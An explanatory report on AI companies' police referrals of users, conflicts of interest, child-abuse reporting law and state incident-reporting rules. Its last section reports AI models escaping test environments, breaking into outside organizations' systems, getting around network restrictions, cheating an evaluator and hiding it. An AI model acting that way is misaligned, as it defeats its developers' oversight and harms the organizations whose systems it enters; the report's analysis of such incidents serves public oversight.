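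### Four conflicts inside an AI developer

Four interests of an AI developer can distort its decisions about calling the police, and they don't all push the same way.

| The company's interest | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting its staff and executives | Too many referrals of threats against the company | The people who decide may know the target, or be the target |
| Protecting the product's reputation for privacy | Too few referrals | Users may leave if they think the company informs on them |
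| Avoiding liability for missed threats | Too many referrals | Victims can sue over a missed threat, but a harmless user has little recourse |
| Keeping control of evidence about the product's part in a harm | Too few referrals, or incomplete ones | Police and plaintiffs may read the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages |

Users react badly to news of referrals. When OpenAI described its policy in 2025, the technology news site Futurism quoted Michelle Martin, a labor researcher at Harvard Law School, who called ChatGPT a "surveillance, theft and death machine." In July 2026 Anthropic adopted its own clause on sharing data in good faith. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, argued that the clause was no worse than rivals' but would still damage Anthropic, which had marketed itself as the trustworthy company.

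A company that fears this reaction can refer fewer users, or refer just as many and disclose less about it. Disclosing less is easier because users can't see referrals. So this conflict may push companies to hide the number of referrals more than to reduce it.

Fear of lawsuits pushes AI companies to report more to the police. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic when the Standard asked him about its police reports. A company that stays silent faces "significant liability" if a crime follows, he said, and as AI companies become more hated there is "more pressure on them to over-disclose," even about people the police shouldn't be looking at. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* repeated his comments. Courts have not settled whether companies are liable in such cases,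 but the risk of a suit is enough to affect a cautious lawyer's advice.

A suit against OpenAI illustrates the lawyers' concern. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, says a ChatGPT user stalked her. According to Hoodline (2026), a local news site, she alleges that OpenAI deactivated the man's account in August 2025 and that human reviewers then restored it without warning the people he might target. She says she sent OpenAI a formal notice of abuse that November, with copies to the San Francisco police and the FBI, and that the company acknowledged it but did nothing more. In January 2026 police arrested the man on four felony charges, including making a bomb threat.

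Doe's case also involves the fourth conflict. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man's belief that she was manipulative and he was in the right. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, and the authorities released him because of a procedural error. According to Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend*, she then asked for his transcripts to protect herself, and her lawyer said OpenAI could provide information about the man's location and plans if it cooperated. The same transcripts would help her prove her claims against the company.

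OpenAI may have a lawful reason to withhold a user's messages. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it generally bars a provider from giving those messages to another private person, even one with a subpoena. That makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company that withholds messages is obeying the law or protecting itself.

Developers guard evidence about their own models too. In August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for logs of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic hadn't released them and hadn't fully answered most of his questions. Those logs don't concern users, but a company that is slow to release records of its models' failures may be just as slow when the failure happens in a chat.

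Suppose two users make equally serious threats, one against the company's office and one against an ex-girlfriend. Concern for staff and fear of a lawsuit both favor reporting the first, and few customers would object on privacy grounds to a company reporting a bomb threat against itself. Fear of a lawsuit also favors reporting the second, but the company's staff are not at risk, and a report could reveal that the chatbot had spent weeks agreeing with the user about his ex-girlfriend. Given these incentives, companies can be expected to have a lower threshold for reporting threats against themselves than for reporting threats against other people.

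### Threats against the companies themselves

AI companies have good reasons to take threats seriously. In April 2026 a man from Texas allegedly threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's house. He then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where, according to the criminal complaint, he told security staff he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside." Fortune (2026) reported that police found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, and a document threatening Altman on him. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty.

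Five days after the attack on Altman's house, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee who had swiped a badge. He told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt, and police made no arrest. A Wall Street Journal investigation, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), found police records of several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. That same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened online to skin employees' children.

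Employers have ordinary reasons to report threats to the police. US law requires them to protect workers from recognized hazards that could cause death or serious injury. Since July 2024, California has also required most employers to keep a workplace violence prevention plan and log violent incidents, including threats. A police report creates a record that can help an employer get a restraining order later, even if officers do nothing at the time.

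Anthropic reported threats against its own executives and employees to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarizes the Standard's reporting. Five of those threats came from conversations with Claude or the company's customer support service, and in all five cases Anthropic gave the police information that identified the user.

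On July 29, a user told Claude that they were taking 20 pounds of C4, a plastic explosive, to Anthropic's San Francisco office that afternoon, and told it to call 911. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and an emergency number. Anthropic filed a police report the next day and gave police the user's email address, phone number and billing address. Its threat analyst told the police that he didn't find the threat credible because no attack had happened, and that the offices were closed that week.

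In June, an Oklahoma man who wanted a refund and couldn't reach a human wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. The Anthropic security employee who handled the case found the threat credible. The employee had run a background check and found a criminal history involving violence, though he noted that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man, who still uses Claude, told the Standard that he had written the message out of anger over more than $1,000 in credits and that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do."

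Another user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights." The employee who spoke to the police wanted a record because the company takes threats seriously, but he wasn't worried for his own safety. Police did not arrest the user, who later told the Standard that he had been joking and was embarrassed. The Focal dates the message to August 2026, while Common Dreams puts the police report in 2025.

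Anthropic had told the police that this man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic," but it refused to show them his messages, citing an internal policy. This kept the rest of his chats private, but officers had to take the word of the company he had threatened unless they got a warrant. In a later case, Anthropic gave the FBI the messages and account data of a user in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters. Korean police visited him and found nothing dangerous, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). It is unclear why Anthropic shared messages in one case and not in the other.

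On their face, these threats were serious. The July message named a place, a weapon and a time, so it would probably have met OpenAI's stricter threshold regardless of the target. It seems odd that Anthropic gave police a user's details after the threatened time had passed, even though its own analyst did not believe the threat. The report came too late to stop an attack, and if the purpose was to create a record, Anthropic could perhaps have kept one itself.

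Federal law may make it easier for a company to report threats against itself than threats against others. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a company that reports a threat against a stranger usually has to rely on the emergency exception. But another exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(c)(3), lets a provider disclose customer records, even without an emergency, when necessary to protect its own "rights or property." A name and a billing address are customer records, and a bomb in the office would damage the provider's property. A threat to shoot an executive fits this exception less well, because the statute mentions property but not staff.

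None of this proves that Anthropic has a lower threshold for reporting threats against itself. As Constantin described, it also reported the Florida woman who allegedly threatened a sheriff's office rather than Anthropic. The evidence does not show how many equally doubtful threats against other people Anthropic saw and did not report. The five chat cases are also hard to interpret without the total number of referrals. If Anthropic referred users at the rate OpenAI did in the third quarter of 2026, about 800 a year, five would be less than 1% of its referrals, but if it referred 20 a year, five would be a quarter.

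Anthropic has said little about these reports in public. It told the Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process," and that this lets it catch escalation early. According to the Journal, Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the police. This could mean that the process identifies the right people, or that the company tracks a great many. Knowing how many people it tracks would help settle which.

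Anthropic is unlikely to be the only developer that does this. OpenAI has faced the more serious attack, but its figure of "over 200" referrals doesn't show how many involved threats against OpenAI. Google, Microsoft and xAI reserve the right to share user data to protect themselves. There seems to be no reporting from police records on how Google, Meta or xAI handle threats made in their chatbots, perhaps only because nobody has asked the police departments near their offices.

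Spending on bodyguards roughly indicates how seriously companies take threats to their executives. Lin (2026) reports in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* that Anthropic spent $2.75 million protecting Amodei in 2025, more than four times his salary but a fraction of what Meta spent on Mark Zuckerberg. Lin also reports that threats against AI executives rose sevenfold in 2026.

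### Watching protesters

Anthropic's security staff also watch for protests. In October 2026 Boguslaw, an investigative reporter writing in The American Prospect, a left-leaning US magazine, described an incident that two of the company's security managers had recounted on a podcast the year before. An Anthropic executive was in a large city when organizers moved a protest forward. Samdesk, which Anthropic pays for risk alerts, gave the company an hour's warning. The security team changed the route and brought the executive into a hotel through a service entrance.

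Boguslaw also found a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist, paying up to $230,000, who would investigate global threats "including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism" and attacks by foreign states on AI companies. On the podcast, a manager said the goal was to move from reacting to "predictive and preventative" work. Boguslaw called this a "pre-crime" approach. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's request for comment.

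That label overstates the facts. Organizers usually want people to know about a protest, and steering an executive around one doesn't stop anyone from protesting. Many large companies buy alerts like Samdesk's. Boguslaw's article gives no evidence that Anthropic reported anyone to the police for protesting or searched Claude conversations for activists.

The word "activism" in that list is a fair reason for concern, though, because private security has a bad record of monitoring activists. In the late 1930s, a US Senate committee led by Robert La Follette Jr. documented how employers had paid detective agencies to spy on union organizers. An intelligence team whose job includes activism could begin doing the same without anyone deciding that it should. Around the time of the article, the guards who patrol OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices authorized a strike over pay, and Anthropic told employees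 it would be best to work from home. Striking is a kind of activism, and most of what striking guards do is lawful.

An AI developer could also learn far more than a detective agency. Someone who organizes a protest against Anthropic may well use Claude to draft the leaflet. If the intelligence team could look up that person's chats, it could read the plans, the list of supporters and anything else the organizer had told Claude. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it has a rule against this.

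### Checking reports in which the company is the target

The simplest safeguard is to separate corporate security from user safety. Reviewers who serve the company's users and the public would decide whether to report a chat to the police, using the same threshold whoever the target is. Corporate security would guard buildings and people and have no access to chats.

Anthropic already has separate teams, at least on paper. Anthropic says its Safeguards Team enforces its usage policy. The intelligence specialist in the advertisement would join a different group, called Global Safety, Intelligence, and Security. But security employees dealt with the police over the threats made in chats, so information evidently passes between the two teams.

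If security staff and reviewers were strictly separated, reviewers would see only the chat and miss relevant facts. The security employee in the Oklahoma case knew about the man's criminal record, which made the threat look more serious, and the analyst in the July case knew that the offices were closed, which made that threat look less serious. It would be better for security staff to send what they know to the reviewers, who would send nothing back unless they found a real danger. An executive named in a threat should have no part in the decision. Even so, both teams ultimately answer to the same chief executive, who is often the person under threat.

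Independent review of every case in which the company was the target would deal with that problem. Because an attack may be imminent, the review would have to come after the referral, but it could happen within days.

The reviewer could also test for bias. Someone would remove the company's name from the chats, so that a threat against "Anthropic's office" became a threat against "an office," and mix them with threats against other people. Experienced reviewers would then say which cases they would refer. If they dismissed most of the threats against the company that it had reported, its threshold for reporting them was probably too low. The method is imperfect because a message about a refund or Claude's behavior may still reveal the target.

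Reviewing only the company's reports would catch those it should not have made, but would miss a threat it ignored because the transcript made its chatbot look bad. So the reviewer should also examine dismissed cases in which the chatbot had encouraged the user.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Anthropic already publishes a report on government requests for user data. The report for July to December 2025 lists two requests for the content of conversations, 20 for other account data and no emergency requests. It has no line for users whom Anthropic reported on its own initiative. A reader could conclude that police had obtained chats from Anthropic only twice in six months, when the company may also have volunteered others. Adding the total number of referrals Anthropic started, and the number in which it was the target, would take little work and reveal nothing about any user.

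The figures would be more useful if they included outcomes. Suppose a company refers 20 users to the police for threats against itself, and police find a real danger in one case (5%). It also refers 100 users for threats against other people, and police find a real danger in 20 (20%). The gap would suggest that the company calls the police more readily when it is the target. Researchers use the same reasoning to test whether police search some groups of drivers on weaker grounds than others.

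Readers would learn very little from the comparison with only five cases. Even if one in five such threats were real, police would still have about a one-in-three chance of finding no real danger in any of the five. A regulator could pool the figures from several developers over a few years, but only if the developers all counted the same way.

Police could also help, which fits Sparrow's advice that they should shape private arrangements. A department could ask any company that reports a user to state whether the company is the target and whether its staff believe the threat. If staff don't, officers could ask for the messages before visiting the user, and get a warrant if the company refuses. San Francisco officers apparently recorded the doubts of Anthropic's analyst in their reports, which is how the public learned of them.

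Official oversight can also give a private program more credibility than it deserves. Sparrow describes how the British government refused for decades to regulate private security firms, partly because regulating them would make it seem responsible for an industry it didn't trust. The larger firms wanted regulation because government approval would help them sell their services. AI developers might welcome an outside reviewer for the same reason, particularly one that couldn't publish its findings.

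## What mandatory reporting does in practice

Legislators could reduce a company's power to choose whom it reports by setting the criteria in law. The United States has required online providers to report child sexual abuse material since the late 1990s. This is the longest-running and largest US reporting duty for online content, so it offers the best evidence of how a duty to report violent threats might work.

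### From the provider to the police

The duty begins when a provider has "actual knowledge" of apparent abuse material on its service. An employee may find an image, a user may complain, or software may match an upload to a known file. The provider then files a report with the CyberTipline, the online system that NCMEC has run since 1998. NCMEC's staff label the images, try to locate the user and the child, and send the report to a police agency that can act on it. In the United States, that is often one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children, whose officers decide whether to investigate.

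A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time. But Staca Shehan, a vice president of NCMEC, told a Senate subcommittee that the law does not require providers to look for abuse material, remove it after reporting it, or send timely and useful details (*Testimony of Staca Shehan*, 2026).

A company that doesn't search for child sexual abuse material has little to report, and a high count may just mean that a company searches harder than its rivals. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but only about 300 filed reports in 2025, and five of them filed more than three-quarters of the total, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. At the end of that year, 78 companies were using NCMEC's list of hashes, the digital fingerprints of known files.

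NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. About 77% concerned uploads by users outside the United States. NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. It classed more than 4.5 million as "informational," either because the company had supplied too little information for police to act on or because the image had gone viral and many people had already reported it.

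### The reports from Amazon's training data

NCMEC tied 1.5 million of the 2025 reports, about 7%, to generative AI (AI that produces text or images), up from 67,000 in 2024. In July 2025, when only half the year's figures were in, The New York Times reported the rise under a headline about AI-generated abuse images "flooding the internet."

Most of the rise came from Amazon, which had been scanning material from the public web before using it to train AI models and reported every apparent match with a known abuse image. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* pointed out that Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and that none of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image. NCMEC's form had a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI." Companies ticked it for new AI-made images, for old images in training data, and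 for text prompts asking for abuse material, so NCMEC often couldn't tell which they meant.

The reports were also nearly useless to police. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they didn't even include the reported files. None of the 1.1 million reports Amazon filed that year contained location or suspect information. This is partly because a file copied from the public web has no user account attached, but Amazon could have given the address of the page it came from, and has since begun to do so.

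Most of the files were not abuse material. An Amazon spokesperson admitted that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). In April 2026, after employees had checked the matches, Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that 4,376 of 1,098,047 were abuse material. It retracted the other 99.6%.

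Amazon's software wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the billions of files it scanned, but almost every flag was wrong because real abuse images were so rare in the data. The law gave Amazon little reason to be more careful, since a company can be fined for failing to make a report but not for making mistaken ones.

The correction has spread slowly. A later version of NCMEC's statistics page, *Generative AI (GAI)*, puts AI-related reports for 2025 at "more than 400,000," which would be about 2% of all reports, excluding those Amazon retracted. In half of those AI-related reports, it is still unclear how anyone used AI. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a leading machine learning conference, still described more than 440,000 reports from early 2025 as concerning "AI-generated material."

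### What individual AI developers report

Developers' own figures come from transparency pages and letters to the Senate. The figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies by how much abuse material passes through their services.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1,098,047, of which 4,376 were real | Not yet published | Files in training data |
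| xAI | More than 135,000 | More than 127,000 by April 22 | Reports, often several about one user |
| OpenAI | 75,027 (January–June) | 126,597 (January–June) | Reports, including follow-ups on serious cases |
| Anthropic | 5,618 | 15,079 (January–June) | Pieces of content in 2025, reports in 2026 |

More than 90% of xAI's reports originally gave police too little information about the user to act on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. NCMEC met with xAI's staff and eventually escalated the problem to the company's affiliate, X Corp. Fernández (2026), an xAI executive, told the committee that by January 10, 2026, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more detail. If these resubmissions covered all of its 2025 reports, xAI had filed an average of nearly five reports per user.

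NCMEC named 12 companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offense happened. Besides Amazon and xAI, the list included Character Technologies, which runs companion chatbots, and the image-generation company Invoke AI.

Anthropic made 15,079 reports in early 2026, of which 12,614 came from matches with known files (Anthropic, 2026). Another 2,018 came from a classifier for uncatalogued abuse images, and 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. Reports that depended on judging what someone wrote or intended were therefore about 1% of the total.

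### The Stanford study of overloaded police

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest independent account of the system, but it predates Amazon's large volume of reports. The researchers, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defense attorneys and staff at technology companies and NCMEC, and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters.

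Officers said they received far more reports than they could investigate, but the harder problem was choosing between them. Two reports might each show that a user had uploaded one illegal image. Investigating one would lead nowhere, while investigating the other would reveal that the user was abusing a child, and an officer could not tell from the reports which to open first.

The companies caused much of this. Many left important fields blank or entered wrong data, sometimes because executives would not assign engineers to the reporting software. Some also failed to mark memes, meaning illegal images that people share in outrage or as a bad joke, so officers spent hours closing cases that were never promising. NCMEC struggled to build better sorting tools because technology companies kept hiring away its technical staff. Companies had to keep evidence for only 90 days at the time, so they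 might have deleted it before an officer followed up.

Two rough estimates put the share of US reports that led to an arrest at 5% and 7.6%. One came from testimony to Congress and the other from a single officer, and neither covers reports sent to federal agencies. A low arrest rate doesn't mean the system has failed. An officer in one state estimated that 3.8% of the state's reports in 2022 led police to rescue a child or help a child being blackmailed with sexual images, and interviewees overwhelmingly wanted to keep the system. But nobody knows how many of the neglected reports would have led to an abuser, and police have no legal duty to tell NCMEC what became of a report.

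### What has changed since 2024

The REPORT Act became law in May 2024, weeks after the Stanford researchers published their study. It requires companies to keep reported material for a year. It also let NCMEC use cloud storage, which providers had refused to sell it for fear of liability. Since January 2026, police have been able to send NCMEC seized images electronically instead of mailing hard drives. Pfefferkorn (2024) noted in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that many of these changes were already under way and that an industry group had published free guidance on writing reports.

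The Act also required companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child to commit a sexual offense. Trafficking reports from online platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. Shehan took this as proof that the voluntary system had hidden most of the problem, and a rise that steep does reflect the new duty far more than any change in crime. But Microsoft, Google, Discord and X all filed fewer CyberTipline reports after the Act passed, according to Axios' *Blackburn presses Big Tech on REPORT Act compliance* (2025).

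The Act did little to improve the quality of reports. In March 2026 NCMEC described serious faults at eight companies that together filed 81% of the previous year's reports. TikTok routinely sent material that had nothing to do with child exploitation and would not commit to a date for fixing this. Only 4% of reports from the dating app Grindr included any location information. Meta (2026) wrote that it was "disappointed" by NCMEC's description of Meta's reports.

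Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to all eight companies in April. By August, NCMEC said that each had improved substantially, and Amazon had begun having people check matches from the public web before reporting them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* credits the senator's inquiry, which is only partly right because xAI had finished resubmitting its reports three months before he wrote. NCMEC has no power to penalize a company for a useless report, and several companies had put it off for a year or more. But they fixed their reports within months once a committee chairman had named them in public.

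### Why Congress doesn't order companies to search

A law that made companies search for abuse material could make offenders harder to convict. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private parties. If a company searches its own servers and finds something illegal, it can give this to the police, who don't need a warrant to look at what the company has already seen. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), a case in which employees of a delivery company had opened a damaged parcel and found white powder.

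The Fourth Amendment applies to a private company's search if the company acts on the government's behalf. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied it to drug tests that private railroads gave their workers under federal regulations. This included tests that the regulations allowed but did not require, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them and made plain that it wanted the results. If Congress ordered every provider to scan every account, defendants would argue that each scan was a government search without a warrant. A judge who agreed could exclude the images and much of the evidence police found by following up on them.

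This outcome isn't certain. The Court upheld the railroads' tests anyway because of the danger that an impaired train crew poses, and a judge might find scanning for abuse images reasonable too. But thousands of prosecutions would depend on that ruling. Current law avoids the risk by stating that providers need not monitor users or search for violations. Appeals courts have accepted this distinction between requiring reports and requiring searches. In *United States v. Richardson* (2010) and *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), defendants argued that the duty to report had made AOL an agent of the government when it scanned their email, and both lost.

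### *United States v. Ackerman*

NCMEC is in a more awkward position. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL closed the account and sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four images and confirmed that they appeared to be abuse images. Police then identified Walter Ackerman as the sender.

The federal appeals court in Denver held that the analyst had carried out a government search. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, reasoned that federal law gives NCMEC duties and powers that no ordinary private group has, such as running the CyberTipline for the police and lawfully possessing abuse material. Even if NCMEC were private, he added, it had acted as the government's agent. The analyst had also gone further than AOL, whose staff had never opened the email or looked at the other three images. The courts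 later admitted the evidence against Ackerman anyway, finding that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

Because of the ruling, NCMEC may turn companies into government agents too if it tells them what to look for, so for years it hesitated to put even basic advice in writing. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* suggested that another nonprofit publish a list of the details police need. NCMEC did release guidelines in 2024 on the new duties under the REPORT Act.

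### The split over unopened files

Companies often report a match without anyone looking at the file, because they have too many to review or want to spare their staff from seeing them. Appeals courts disagree on whether police may then open the file without a warrant.

| Case | Appeals court | Company that matched the file | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Reddick* (2018) | Fifth Circuit (Texas and nearby states) | Microsoft | No warrant needed; opening the file only confirmed the match |
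| *United States v. Miller* (2020) | Sixth Circuit (Ohio, Michigan and nearby states) | Google | No warrant needed; the match made the content virtually certain |
| *United States v. Wilson* (2021) | Ninth Circuit (California and other western states) | Google | Warrant needed; the court threw out the conviction |
| *United States v. Maher* (2024) | Second Circuit (New York and nearby states) | Google | Warrant needed, but the evidence stayed in because police had acted in good faith |

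The judges who required a warrant thought that a match only labels a file, and that an officer learns what is in it by opening it. The others thought that the officer learns nothing that matters, because a matching file is a copy of one that somebody has already examined. Courts have even disagreed about the same search, as when a California state court upheld the search in Luke Wilson's case before the Ninth Circuit ruled for him.

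Amazon's experience weakens the argument that a match is almost certain to be correct, though it involved web files rather than users' email. Matches can be that reliable when software looks for exact copies, but those made under Amazon's looser setting were wrong 99.6% of the time. A judge who relies on a match's accuracy would need to know how the company had set its software.

Many police departments now get a warrant before opening any file that the company has not confirmed viewing. The warrant is often easy to get, but officers must wait for it before they can see which case is worst. Companies can prevent this delay only by having their own staff look at the images.

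### From abuse images to threatening words

Hash matching works for abuse images because the files stay the same as people copy them. NCMEC's analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash to the shared list, which held 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. Nobody could build such a list for threats, because harmless people use the same words as attackers.

The law also treats abuse images and violent writing differently. Possessing an abuse image is a crime in itself, so a reviewer who recognizes one has little left to decide. Most violent writing is lawful, and under *Counterman* even a frightening message is not always a punishable threat. Cheon and colleagues also decline to use the abuse-material rule as a model for private chats. They group it with the rules for public posts, which people write for others to read.

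Threats are easier to work with than abuse images in one respect, because developers can collect as many written threats as they like. They generally can't lawfully train or test their systems on abuse images, as Kale and colleagues explain.

The REPORT Act is a closer test of mandatory reporting for words, because enticement often consists of messages that someone has to interpret. NCMEC received 1.4 million enticement reports in 2025, two and a half times as many as the year before. More than 800 described an adult who had traveled to meet a child. But NCMEC found consistency and quality problems in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on enticement and trafficking, and police could not pursue many of them. It also criticized more than 143,900 enticement reports from Snapchat because they often included too little of the conversation to be useful.

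These figures suggest that companies meet a duty to report what users say by sending large numbers of fragments. They don't show how companies would handle threats, since new duties often work badly at first and Snapchat has since begun to send more of the chat history. A law requiring threat reports, as British Columbia has proposed, would need to specify their contents, including the surrounding conversation, the user's likely location and the reviewer's reasons.

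Delay would also do more harm with threats of violence, because a report about an attack planned for Friday can't wait some weeks, as a report about an old image often can. NCMEC marked about one report in 400 as urgent in 2025, but nearly every threat report worth sending would be urgent. Companies now choose whether to contact the FBI or a local police department, and no clearinghouse sorts what they send. Congress could create one, but under the reasoning in *Ackerman* it would probably count as part of the government, and its staff might need a warrant to read anything the company's reviewers had not read.

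The split over unopened files would matter even more for chats. A classifier's guess that a user is dangerous falls far short of the certainty that persuaded the courts in *Reddick* and *Miller*. Even in Texas or Ohio, courts might well exclude the evidence if police opened a chat without a warrant when only software had flagged it. Officers can usually read the passages a human reviewer has already read without a warrant, but perhaps not the rest of the user's history. Companies that want their referrals to hold up in court therefore have a reason to use human reviewers, whatever they promise in their policies.

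A law that required company staff to read every flagged chat could look like an order to search, with the consequences that Congress has avoided for abuse material. Applying the reporting duty only to chats that a reviewer has already read, as Lior proposes, would be safer, although a company could then avoid the duty by not reading chats.

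## Whether companies report their own failures

When an AI developer reports a safety incident, it gives evidence about itself, unlike a company that reports a user for an abuse image or a threat.

People affected by an AI failure often can't report it because they don't know it happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Fortune (2026). It found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and gained access to the systems of real organizations, and later found a fourth. Two of the first three organizations hadn't noticed, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*.

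Before these events, developers wrote more about their users' misconduct than about their own failures. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents, although OpenAI regularly published reports on malicious users.

### What the state laws count as an incident

Three US states now require developers to report some of their own failures. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three cover "frontier models," which took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and they define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

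- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm. This means a risk of one event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evades control.
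- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk."

The first three kinds require harm to have happened. Only the deception clause covers a near miss, and the developer is the first to decide whether the risk has materially increased.

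Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach depends on that clause. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Nobody is known to have been injured, so the breach would count only as deception. It probably qualifies, because a cybersecurity test isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer. But OpenAI could argue that the breach didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report in California, because the law keeps the reports secret.

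### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The starting point may matter more than the length of the deadline. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Under California's wording, OpenAI could say it discovered the incident in July, but a New York regulator could ask whether the facts engineers had in May were enough to start the 72 hours.

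If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

SB 53 exempts incident reports entirely from California's public-records law. The exemption has no time limit and covers even reports that contain nothing sensitive. The legislature's stated reason was that publishing the reports could endanger people or interfere with the response to an incident.

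The public instead gets a yearly summary. From January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train frontier models, so the office will struggle to say anything useful about two or three incidents without identifying the company. If a summary reports no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing went wrong, whether what went wrong fell outside the definition of an incident, or whether a developer failed to report it.

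New York's exemption and summary work the same way under the State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment that gave the RAISE Act its final form. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million at most, and a repeat violation $3 million.

From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, with redactions. The auditor may not have a financial stake in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks, not its separate section on incident reporting. An auditor could still examine incident reporting indirectly, because each framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents,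 and the developer must follow it.

The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay." Serious incidents include those that lead, even indirectly, to one person's death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights also count. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A breach like the one at Hugging Face might therefore have to be reported to the AI Office within a week, though it is uncertain how far the duty applies to models that a company is still testing.

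| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yearly anonymized summary, from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly anonymized summary, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | Redacted audits, from 2028; yearly anonymized summary, by 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million |
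| EU AI Act | The AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The Act requires no publication of reports | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |

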